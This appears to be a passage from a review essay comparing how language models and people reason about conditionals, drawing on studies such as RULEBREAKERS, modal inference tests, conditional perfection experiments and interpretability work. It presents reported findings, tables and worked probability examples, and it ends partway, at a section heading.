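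Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, tested seven models on 25,600 arguments. Half were "rulebreakers", such as "If Anne is in Sweden, she is not in Stockholm. Anne is in Stockholm. So she is not in Sweden." Each rulebreaker has a partner that differs only in the name of the country. If Germany replaces Sweden in this example, it is right to conclude that Anne is not in Germany. Some pairs use a category and a member of it, such as brass instruments and the trumpet, instead of a country and its capital. Half of the arguments use "or" instead of "if": Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, she is not in Sweden, so she is in Stockholm.

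The models answered questions such as whether the premises entail the conclusion. The main measure is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model rejects the rulebreaker and accepts its partner. Guessing would give 25%, and always saying yes would give 0%. The last column of the table shows paired accuracy with a different wording, explained below.

| Model | Rejects rulebreakers | Accepts partners | Paired accuracy | Paired accuracy, reworded |
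|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 86% | 61% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 100% | 50% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 91% | 48% | 40% |
| Phi-3 medium | 38% | 90% | 29% | 45% |
| Phi-3 mini | 21% | 100% | 21% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 100% | 15% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7% | 100% | 7% | 31% |

The models score low mainly because they accept rulebreakers. Ignorance of geography does not explain this, because Chan and colleagues excluded 20 cities that at least one model had failed to place in the expected country.

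In classical logic, though, "yes" is the correct answer if the question is whether the premises entail the conclusion. The argument has a valid form, and adding the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden doesn't make it invalid. That fact makes the premises contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A model could therefore accept that the conclusion follows from the premises without being wrong about where Anne is.

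Chan and colleagues also asked whether the conclusion was correct "based on the provided context and commonsense knowledge", a question to which this defense applies less well. GPT-4o still accepted 80% of the rulebreakers, and Gemma 2 accepted 91%. Both did better when the first premise also began "Suppose we are told that" and the second began "However, as a matter of fact" (the wording used for the last column), but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the rulebreakers. A literal reading of "entail" therefore can't explain most of their mistakes.

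The claim that people would do better rests on three earlier studies, with 28, 41 and 80 participants. People in these studies generally avoided conclusions they could see were false, and in one study they were more likely to avoid them when they knew the places involved. Chan and colleagues did not give their problems to people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

#### Possible causes

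For six of the models, Chan and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to "yes" when that was its answer. All six gave "yes" a higher average probability on the ordinary arguments than on the rulebreakers. For Llama 3 8B the averages were 90% and 77%, and for Gemma 2 almost 100% and 98%. Chan and colleagues see this as a latent ability to tell the two kinds apart. But "Stockholm" appears with "Sweden" in text much more often than with "Germany", so the gap could reflect familiar word pairings rather than sensitivity to the contradiction.

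They also examined two possible causes of the mistakes. One is that a model that is less certain where a city is might treat its name as a mere symbol. Five of the seven models were slightly more confident about the city's country in the pairs they got right, but the largest difference was about 3 percentage points, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B were less confident in the pairs they got right.

The other possible cause is that the second premise, about where Anne is, has too little influence on the answer. The two Llama models had the highest paired accuracy, and the second premise also had the most influence on them relative to the first premise. But Gemma 2 ranked third on this measure and last in accuracy, so this cause doesn't explain its result, and neither does the first.

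Models did particularly well with places such as Mexico City and Kuwait City, where the contradiction is visible in the names. This suggests that they were comparing words more than places.

Some methods for improving models' reasoning make the problem worse. A system called LogicLM has a model translate sentences into logical symbols, then passes them to a program that checks whether the conclusion follows. The translation removes the only difference between a rulebreaker and its partner, because "Sweden" and "Germany" both become A. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, LogicLM reduced paired accuracy from 51% to 31%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on propositional logic reduced that model's paired accuracy from 61% to 19%.

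Ordinary step-by-step prompting, by contrast, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's paired accuracy to 65%. The seven models in the main test all date from 2024 and answered immediately, so the results may be a poor guide to current reasoning models, which could detect the contradiction while writing out their steps.

### "Must" and "might"

Modus tollens can also fail because of the words in the premises. Suppose a dog called Fido is either inside or in the garden, but we don't know which. If he isn't inside, he must be in the garden. But it's not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. Modus tollens would have us conclude that he is inside, which doesn't follow from what we know.

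The argument has gone wrong somewhere, because we don't know where Fido is. If we swapped the two places, the same argument would prove that he is in the garden. "Must" here describes what our information rules out. Denying that Fido must be in the garden only means that we aren't sure he is there, and it doesn't follow that he is inside.

Holliday and colleagues gave 29 models arguments of this form, along with versions in which the second premise uses "might not" (Fido might not be in the garden) instead of "it's not the case that he must". The two premises are equivalent, and the models generally agreed that each follows from the other. Yet many models inconsistently accepted the argument with "must" and rejected the one with "might not".

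Their explanation is that models overgeneralize from simple cases. The version with "must" looks like modus tollens because its second premise is the consequent with a negation in front. The version with "might not" doesn't look like modus tollens, so models don't apply the rule to it. They also found a similar inconsistency in arguments with "or", which persisted in GPT-4 models that reasoned step by step. Asking the leading models all the related questions in a single conversation didn't solve the problem either, and their consistency depended heavily on the order of the questions.

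Modus ponens has a troublesome case too, which the philosopher Vann McGee described in 1985. Suppose three teams are left in a tournament, and the chances of winning are 75% for the Lakers, 20% for the Warriors and 5% for the Celtics. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is 80% likely that the Warriors won't win. Modus ponens gives the conclusion "If the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will". By the Equation, the probability of this conclusion is

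0.05 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.20.

The premises have a total uncertainty of 0.2 and the conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.8, so the inference is not probabilistically valid. If "if" were the material conditional, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.80, and its uncertainty would not exceed that of the premises. Holliday and colleagues asked models whether such a conclusion must be likely when the first premise is certain and the second is likely. The models that did best on ordinary inferences all answered yes when they responded immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped substantially, but most still answered yes surprisingly often.

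These models seem to have overextended a few familiar patterns rather than treated "if" as the material conditional. On the material reading, "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" implies "If it's raining hard, it's not raining". The models largely rejected this inference, as people do. Told that a match will light if someone strikes it, they also largely refused to infer that it will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it.

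#### Experts disagree about the answer key

Holliday and colleagues compared the models with what experts report about human judgments, not with results from an experiment on people. They also count the Fido argument as controversial. Some theorists think it is invalid, and others think it only seems invalid because the meaning shifts between the premises.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with arguments of the form "If A is B, then it is certain that A is C; it is not certain that A is C; so A is not B". Unlike the previous test, its answer key seems to count these as valid. They make up an eighth of its 480 syllogisms about what is certain, so a model that rejected them every time, as people apparently do in the Fido case, would lose 12.5 percentage points.

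The matching problems about duties don't have this difficulty, because whether someone has a duty doesn't depend on how much we know about them. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia doesn't have to, she is not a first-year student. Without worked examples or step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o was right on 78% of the syllogisms about duties and 63% of those about certainty. The disputed pattern could account for part of that gap.

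#### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the Fido arguments on the models of 2026. The closest test is by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, who gave 29 models 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". One valid pattern is a version of modus ponens: if Savir goes to the party then Ashwin will, and Savir will probably go, so Ashwin will probably go. One invalid pattern infers that both will probably go from the premises that each of them probably will. (If each has a 60% chance of going and they decide independently, the chance that both go is only 36%.)

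Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was yes and its accuracy on those where it was no. Only 9 of the 29 models beat the 50% expected from guessing. The table divides the results for four of the newer models by whether the inference was valid and whether the question was affirmative ("Is it true that…?") or negative ("Is it false that…?" or "Does it not follow that…?").

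| Model | Valid, affirmative | Invalid, affirmative | Valid, negative | Invalid, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 76% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 71% | 24% |

Gemma 4 and Opus 4.7 did well on affirmative questions, so their low overall scores come from the negative ones. Some of these are ambiguous. "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" usually invites the answer "yes, she will", but the answer key treats it as asking whether the statement is incorrect. Sonnet 4.6 matched the key 79% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". A model guessing at random would score about 50%, so 17% suggests that Sonnet consistently took the question the way a person might.

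This doesn't explain the poor results of most of the other models. Even on the affirmative questions alone, only 10 of the 29 beat chance on both valid and invalid inferences. Many of the smaller models favored one answer. Average accuracy on affirmative questions was similar whether they asked if the conclusion followed (68%) or if it was true (71%).

Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which can greatly change a model's score. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) gave models pairs of problems about necessity and possibility. Both problems in a pair had the same premises and conclusion, but their stated rules differed, so the conclusion followed in only one. With the same prompts, turning on reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1%.

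### What listeners add to "if"

In the cases so far, people reject a conclusion that the form of the argument seems to support, but in conversation they also draw conclusions that the form doesn't support. The best-known example is conditional perfection, in which people hear "if you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" and infer "if you don't, I won't".

People don't always perfect a conditional, that is, read "if" as "if and only if". *Discourse Conditions for Conditional Perfection* (2025) reports that perfection is reliable in promises and other inducements, varies in ordinary assertions, and is absent in advice. It attributes this pattern to whether the speaker is listing everything that would be sufficient and is in a position to know. A parent who promises five dollars decides what earns it, but a friend who says "If you take the train, you'll be there by noon" doesn't decide which other ways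 would get you there. *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, by Evcen, Bale and Barner, similarly connects perfection with what the speaker knows and which question the speaker is answering.

With some other conditionals, people do not read "if" as "only if" at all. Biezma and Goebel, in *The pragmatic ingredients to get perfect biscuits*, contrast "If you are hungry, I'll give you some biscuits" with "If you are hungry, there are biscuits on the sideboard". Getting biscuits depends on being hungry in the first sentence, but in the second the biscuits are on the sideboard whether or not anyone is hungry. The "if" clause only gives the situation in which that fact would be useful. Linguists call the second kind biscuit conditionals.

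Since the two sentences begin with the same words, listeners must be using something besides the word "if" to tell them apart. Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021), in *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, propose that they combine two things: what they already believe about how the world works, and what a cooperative speaker would have said in each possible situation. In their model,

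P(situation | sentence) is proportional to P(sentence | situation) × P(situation).

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a child thinks at first that there is an even chance that the money depends on mowing the lawn. The alternative is that her parent will pay anyway, and such a parent would normally just say "I'll give you five dollars". If that parent would use the conditional 10% of the time, and a parent whose payment depends on mowing would use it 90% of the time, then after hearing it the child should think that payment depends on mowing with probability

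(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90.

For the biscuits on the sideboard, the speaker's habits might be the same, but the listener starts from a different belief. Hunger doesn't put biscuits on sideboards, so the initial probability that one depends on the other might be 0.001. The result is then

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.009.

The listener concludes that the biscuits are there anyway. The same procedure leads to opposite readings, depending on what the listener knows about money and biscuits.

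*Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* describes an objection from Noveck and colleagues to the view that perfection is an extra step of this kind. They argue that an extra step should take extra time or appear only as children grow older, and that the evidence suggests the opposite. If they are right, people may interpret "if" as "if and only if" immediately. A model that did the same with a promise would resemble people in that respect, although it would still need to interpret biscuit conditionals differently.

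### Promises and pizza in four languages

Morosi and colleagues tested both readings on 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the important problems, the antecedent was false. One was the earlier problem about whether Paul got 50 euros from Mary when he hadn't mowed the lawn. Another was about whether there is pizza in the oven when John is not hungry and Mary has said, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The expected answers are no for the money and yes for the pizza.

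People gave the expected answer to the standard conditionals more than 88% of the time, and to the biscuit conditionals 57% of the time. The models did much worse than people on these two kinds of conditional, but about as well on control problems where the context stated the answer. Most of the models fell into two groups.

Twelve models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely gave the expected answer to either kind. Morosi and colleagues describe these models as following the truth table. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, treated every "if" as "if and only if", so they gave the expected answer about the money and the wrong one about the pizza. The remaining five fitted neither description. Falcon 7B, for example, tended to say yes to everything.

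| | Standard conditionals ("no money") | Biscuit conditionals ("there is pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Llama's 97% on promises is higher than the human figure, but it scored 17% on biscuit conditionals, so its answers probably did not depend on what Mary meant. Including the biscuit conditionals is the main strength of this experiment, because a high score on promises alone would have been misleading.

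Neither the language nor the type of model made a detectable difference. Across all problems, models trained for reasoning averaged 65% and ordinary generative models 64%, and open models scored about as well as closed ones. The tests took place in October and November 2025, so they don't cover models released since.

### Is "it does not follow" a mistake?

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores are odd, probably because it often replied that it couldn't tell from what Mary had said, and this counted as wrong both times. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's replies into true, false and undetermined, but they sorted the models' replies only into true and false. If Gemini's answers were all true or false, then it said 89% of the time that Paul got money for a lawn he hadn't mowed, and 97% of the time that there was no pizza, a combination that is hard to explain. The anonymized results are public, so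 other researchers could check.

If that is what happened, the reply about Paul is defensible. As with the child who didn't mow the lawn, classical logic and coherence do not settle the answer, and the reply fails only by the cooperative standard.

Answering "no" to the question "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?" could mean that Paul didn't get the money, or that one can't conclude from what Mary says that he did. Someone who reads "if" strictly might mean the second and still be counted as perfecting the conditional. The 88% may therefore overstate how often people perfected it.

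"It does not follow" is harder to defend as an answer about the pizza. A guest who heard "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" and decided that the pizza might not exist would have misunderstood the speaker. The experiment's version is less natural, because Mary is talking about John instead of to him, and the context already states that he isn't hungry and mentions pasta in the fridge. This may be why 43% of people's answers were not the expected one, although Morosi and colleagues cite an earlier English-language study with a nearly identical result.

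The average is also a questionable target for models to match because people were so divided. A figure of 57% could mean that everyone wavered, or that some people always gave the biscuit reading and others never did. In the second case, a model that never gives it would resemble a large minority of people. Each participant saw only three of these problems, which is too few to say much about individuals.

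The label "truth table" may also be misleading. When A is false, the material conditional, de Finetti's table and the Equation all leave open whether B is true, so a model that gives no verdict on whether Paul was paid could be following any of the three. Holliday and colleagues' results on rain and matches suggest that earlier models, at least, were not using the material conditional.

People who prepare data for logic tests face the same ambiguity and usually settle it by convention. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections of sentences paired with logical formulas, flags "X if P" as ambiguous when the sentence may be defining a category. Unless the context makes the meaning clear, it uses the one-way reading, in which P is enough for X but may not be necessary. A model that used this reading too would be correct under that convention but wrong according to Morosi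 and colleagues' answer key.

As with Byrne's task, a fairer test would ask people and models separately what must be true and what is likely, and would let both answer "can't tell". It would also help to add a sentence in which Mary says that Paul could earn the same 50 euros by washing the car. People should then become less sure that he went unpaid, much as Byrne's participants dropped the invalid inferences after reading about the textbook. A model that reads every "if" as "if and only if" would still conclude that he got nothing.

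## Do similar answers show similar reasoning?

Similar answers are weak evidence of similar reasoning, because different methods can lead to the same answer, as supposing and counting do in the card experiments. Researchers learn more when they also look at which questions people and models get wrong, what steps they write down, and what happens inside a model as it answers. Some models work through conditional problems in separate steps, but there is little evidence that people use the same steps.

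### Puzzles a model may already know

As Ivanova warned, a model may have memorized the answers to well-known tests. Memorization could make a model look either logical or human-like on the selection task, because descriptions of the task usually give both the correct cards and the cards most people choose.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) reviews evidence of memorization in mathematics by language models. When one group of researchers changed the details of test problems but kept the solution method the same, models' results varied between versions. Another group found that models did better on arithmetic problems whose terms appeared more often in their training data. The models in this review date from 2024 or earlier.

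*Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a summary by researchers who tested OpenAI models up to GPT-4, describes new versions of two famous reasoning tests, which make memory less useful. In a classic item from one test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Some of the older models made this kind of mistake, as people do. However, the hardest questions for people were not always the hardest for the models, which suggests that people and models were failing for different reasons.

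Replacing the letters and numbers in the selection task may not stop a model from recognizing it, since the four cards and the rule remain. A better test would change the correct answer. For example, the experimenter could add that someone has already turned over the 7 and found a K. Only the A would then need turning, but a model that relied on memory might still choose A and 7.

### Models trained only to continue text

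Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not assume a base model's output is an attempt at the right answer, because the model learns only to continue text. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that answers wrongly may be imitating a textbook accurately.

The same researchers, who also wrote *RULEBREAKERS*, show how a model could seem to reason about "if" without doing so. They used prompts like these:

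- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,"
- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,"

A model could complete both prompts by writing the name that has appeared only once and then repeating the words that came after it. This gives "Sam made dinner" for the first prompt, which is modus ponens, and "Ann had lunch" for the second, which is affirming the consequent. The rule doesn't depend on what "if" means, because it would give the same answers if the first sentence were "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner".

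Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 prompts of each form to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models usually completed both forms as the rule predicts. A psychologist who saw only these answers might conclude that the models, like many people, accept modus ponens and commit a common fallacy.

The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't prove they followed this rule. Ending the prompt with "Therefore" also makes it unnatural to reply that nothing follows. The results still support the recommendation to test instruction-tuned models, whose further training favors correct answers, rather than assume that findings about base models apply to them.

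### Comparing one model with many people

Differences in how people and models give their answers can look like differences in reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students from an earlier experiment on judging probabilities. The students moved a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number from 0 to 100. The students' average answers spanned 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o and 92 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students may have held less extreme beliefs, or they may have tended to leave the slider near its starting point.

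A single model can also match a group's percentages without answering like anyone in it. Each of Wason's early participants may have had a settled answer, while a model that gave their answers in the same proportions would change its answer when asked the same question again. In practice, models often vary less than people do, as in ProbCOPA. Dettki and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the answers reproducible, which leaves almost no variation to compare with that among the 48 students.

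An average can also hide differences between people. Since some people followed P(B|A) for irrelevant conditionals and others seemed to ignore it, a model that always gave the average rating would resemble neither group.

### How people and models solve chains of conditionals

Researchers can study the steps people and models give as well as their final answers. In 2002, Van der Henst and colleagues asked people to think aloud while solving problems about colored marbles in a box. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) gave the same 12 problems to five open models. Each model answered every problem five times, and two annotators read all 300 responses.

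Here is one of the problems. There is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one. If there is an olive marble, there is a brown one. There is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both. Does it follow that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both?

People and models solved such problems in several ways:

- **Supposition:** suppose that there is a pink marble and follow the consequences one by one.
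- **Chain:** link conditionals so that the consequent of each is the antecedent of the next, as in "if pink then olive, if olive then brown".
- **Compound:** combine two statements into a new one, then combine that with another.
- **Diagram:** draw all the possibilities that fit the statements.
- **Symbols:** translate the statements into formal logic or write out a truth table.

The table shows how often people and four of the models used each strategy, as a percentage of all the strategies they used. The last two columns show how often the final answer was correct and how often the reasoning was sound. Guessing would produce correct answers 50% of the time.

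| | Supposition | Chain | Compound | Diagram | Symbols | Correct | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 25% | 19% | 34% | 0% | 100% | not reported |
| Llama 2 70B | 42% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 57% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 11% | 38% | 0% | 9% | 55% | 25% |
| Zephyr 7B | 55% | 17% | 9% | 0% | 17% | 45% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 30% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 47% | 0% |

The most common human strategy, drawing a diagram, never appeared in the models' answers. Mondorf and Plank point out that people had pen and paper, which encourages diagrams. If we leave diagrams out, people's shares become about 32% for suppositions, 38% for chains and 29% for compounds. Llama 2 70B then looks more like people in its use of suppositions and chains, but it still rarely used compounds.

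The models often gave right answers for the wrong reasons. On the pink marble problem, Llama 2 70B supposed that there was a pink marble, worked out that there could not be a black one, and answered that the conclusion was true. It didn't consider the case without a pink marble. There could then be a brown marble, which would mean there was no black one either, so the conclusion does not follow. People sometimes make the same mistake of checking only one case.

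So these models used recognizably human strategies but were far worse than people at applying them. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably make far fewer errors. Newer models might also use different strategies, since reasoning models write much longer solutions. We also can't assume that the written steps produced the answer.

### People, models and a causal standard

Comparing models with people is more informative if researchers also compare both with a formal standard, because they can then see whether people and models depart from it in the same way. Dettki, Lake and colleagues did this with problems about causes. In one problem, students learned that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students and models then judged how likely one of these three conditions was, given information about the others.

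The standard was a causal Bayes net, which represents causal links with arrows and uses probabilities to calculate how evidence about one thing should change beliefs about another. Under this standard, learning that a society is urban should not affect how religious we think it is, because the two causes are independent in the problem. But if we already know that mobility is high, learning that the society is urban should make low interest in religion less likely, because urbanization already explains the mobility, an effect psychologists call explaining away.

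Like people in many earlier experiments, the students broke the first rule by treating one cause as evidence for the other. They also showed only weak explaining away. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the causes as independent, while GPT-3.5 broke that rule even more than the students did. None of the models showed the full pattern of explaining away.

The researchers also fitted a theory of how people make these mistakes. According to this theory, people imagine possible situations, starting with one where everything is present or everything is absent, and then change one detail at a time. If they stop after a few changes, they overestimate how often the causes occur together. The table shows how closely each set of answers correlated with people's and with the best-fitting causal Bayes net. It also shows how many steps of imagining gave the best fit.

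| | Correlation with people | Correlation with causal standard | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.77 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.88 | 39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 0.83 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.88 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 38 |

The theory improved the fit for people and for GPT-3.5, but not for the three stronger models. The fit for GPT-3.5 used so many steps that the starting point would hardly matter, so GPT-3.5's errors probably have a different cause.

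Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most respected independence and showed much stronger explaining away than people. In some versions of the problems, random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" replaced the names of the causes and effects, so that models could not use what they had learned about the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed. The study had no human answers to these versions, so it can't show whether people would be as stable.

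The best models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.85. A related paper, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), reports that asking Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to reason step by step raised its correlation from about 0.34 to 0.85. These correlations measure how similarly people and models rank the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached about 0.85, but it treated the stated causes as almost the only ones that mattered, while people seemed to allow for unstated causes.

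This difference could explain the weak explaining away without any error on people's part. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time and, when present, produces the effect 80% of the time. If nothing else can produce the effect, and the effect occurs without the second cause, the first cause must be present. If the second cause is present too, the probability of the first is

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.80) = 0.55.

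Learning about the second cause therefore lowers the probability by 45 percentage points. Suppose unmentioned causes would also produce the effect half the time. The probability of the first cause is then 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64 without the second cause and 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52 with it. The drop is only 12 points, close to the 10 points that Dettki and colleagues report for people.

The problems left open whether to consider other causes, so both approaches are reasonable. But unmentioned causes do not explain why people treat the two stated causes as evidence for each other, so people seem to have a bias that most of the models lack.

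### Testing a condition and choosing an output

Researchers can also run a model on two prompts, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activity contains information that the model uses.

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used this method on the instruction "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They also swapped the two animals in the rule, which gave four kinds of prompt.

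| Output if above 5 | Number | Is the condition true? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | yes | dog |
| dog | 3 | no | cat |
| cat | 8 | yes | cat |
| cat | 3 | no | dog |

Suppose a model is working on the first prompt and the researchers copy in activity from the last one. The correct answer to both prompts is "dog", but the condition is true in the first and false in the last. If the copied activity represents the word "dog", the model will still output "dog". If it represents the fact that the condition is false, the model will treat the first prompt's condition as false and output "cat".

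Gemma 3 4B processes text in 34 successive layers. Copying the activity at layers 20 to 22 changed the output to "cat" at least 97% of the time, so these layers represent whether the condition is true. Copying it from layer 23 onward left the output as "dog", so the activity there represents the answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar division in two other small models and in six languages. On Gemma 3 4B, the method also worked with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

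The researchers did not find a comparable general mechanism for choosing the output. They found a pattern of activity that reliably switched "dog" and "cat", but in all three models it almost never switched "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, the same pattern also switched "dog" and "cat" when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. The pattern therefore seems tied to those words rather than to the general step of choosing between "then" and "otherwise". A more complicated mechanism could still exist, since the researchers searched only for fairly simple patterns.

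This is good evidence that the models check the condition before they select an answer. But following an instruction is different from judging whether a conditional is true or probable. The word "otherwise" specifies what the model should do when the condition is false, which is the case where theories of "if" differ. The study also doesn't compare the models with people.

*A Implies B (2024)* examined how models draw an inference from a rule. The models read that A or B implies C, that D implies E, and that A and D are true and B is false, and then had to say whether C is true. In three models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, the researchers found four groups of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text. One group found the relevant rule, another passed it on, a third found the relevant facts, and a fourth chose the answer. Most of this processing began only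 after the model had read the question.

The researchers also trained much smaller networks on this task alone. These networks were almost always correct, but they mixed the steps together instead of dividing them among separate groups of components. So even two artificial networks that give the same correct answers can carry out the steps differently.

### When do models learn abstract rules?

The copying rule that could explain the answers about Ann and Sam depends on word position, but some models can do something more abstract. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B short sequences of arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, the model completed a new sequence correctly 95% of the time. Some of its attention heads represented whether a word had the role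 of A or B, regardless of which word it was. Later heads predicted which role should come next, and others retrieved the word with that role.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task to find out when such mechanisms develop. They tested for the mechanisms by replacing a network's internal representation of "A" with that of "B" and checking whether the network then completed the sequence by the opposite rule.

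With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks that had learned only two rules reached 95% accuracy, but the replacement worked just 5% of the time. It worked 95% of the time in networks that had learned ten rules. The networks with two rules had found a different solution that did well on ordinary test problems. With much more training, the replacement began to work on them too, a change that could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

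The design of the network mattered less than the variety of its training data. Even simple networks without attention showed signs of the same mechanism. The results show that training on prediction can produce abstract rules as well as shortcuts. The tasks were sequence puzzles, however, so the results don't show that models represent conditionals this way.

### Do people and models share the causes of their biases?

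A shared bias would be stronger evidence of similar reasoning if it had the same cause in people and models. The closest attempt to find a cause is by Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that models represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. The similarity between "valid" and "harmless", measured as a control, was much lower.

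The influence ran in both directions, so activity associated with "valid" could also make a model call a false statement true. The researchers reduced the bias by adding activity that separates judging validity from judging truth. In Qwen 2.5 32B, this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7, while accuracy stayed at about 82%.

This is strong evidence of a cause, but not the whole explanation. Step-by-step reasoning also greatly reduced the content effect, even though the models' internal representations of "valid" and "true" remained about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two because valid arguments in their training text usually have true premises, but did not test this. The experiments used syllogisms, so the results might differ for conditionals.

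Psychologists often explain the same bias in people by a conflict between fast, intuitive judgment and slower analysis. A model's immediate answers and written reasoning resemble these two processes in that both people and models tend to do better when they take more steps. This similarity in results doesn't show that people represent validity and truth the way these models do.

### Does predicting text lead to human-like reasoning?

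A model trained to predict human writing should plausibly come to reason about "if" much as people do. People write down what they expect to happen in many situations, so a system that predicts their writing well has to learn what they would expect. To continue a story in which a drought has begun, for example, it helps to know that crops are likely to fail. This is close to what people do in the Ramsey test. If people also avoid saying "if A, then B" when A and B are unrelated, a model could learn the relevance effect from the same text.

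The work on ABA and ABB sequences makes this argument more credible, because it shows that prediction can teach a network more than which words go together. The relevance effect that Orth and colleagues found in three of the four models they tested is also consistent with it. However, those models' probabilities for the words of a conditional were only weakly related to the ratings they gave when asked. And if people's writing were the main influence on a model's answers, we would expect models to share people's biases about causes, but most don't. Later training that rewards correct answers may have removed those biases.

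Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version could help separate the two influences, but a base model's answers are hard to interpret. Researchers could instead compare instruction-tuned models whose base models were trained on different text, for example text that includes or excludes conditionals with irrelevant antecedents.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that the similarity is superficial. Models do well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training data, but their accuracy falls quickly on other material. Lappin takes this as a sign that they recognize patterns rather than reason more deeply. Mondorf and Plank's review reports similar evidence from propositional logic, where GPT-4 and other models did worse when the premises came in an unhelpful order, even though the order doesn't affect whether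 a conclusion follows.

Lappin also describes an experiment in which people and models rated how natural each sentence sounded. The best models' ratings correlated closely with people's, at 0.84 to 0.89. But when the researchers showed an image before each sentence, a model's ratings moved toward the middle of the scale while people's hardly changed. People can apparently ignore an image more easily than these models can, a difference that the ratings without images did not reveal.

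Poor results on unfamiliar material are good evidence that a model is using a shortcut, but differences from people's answers are not. The stronger models in the causal experiments differed from people partly because they followed the stated causes more consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even when the causes had meaningless names, so its consistency is unlikely to be superficial. Different models can also solve the same task in different ways, as Li and Webb's networks did, so whether similar answers show similar reasoning may depend on the model and the task.

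A more direct test for conditionals would combine the ratings with an intervention. Researchers could look for the activity that represents a model's estimate of how likely B is, supposing A, and change that activity to raise or lower the estimate. If the model judges "if A, then B" by supposing A, its rating should rise or fall too. If the rating stayed the same, the model would have to be reaching it in some other way, even if the rating closely matched people's.

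## Is a model that reasons like a person more trustworthy than one that reasons like a logician?

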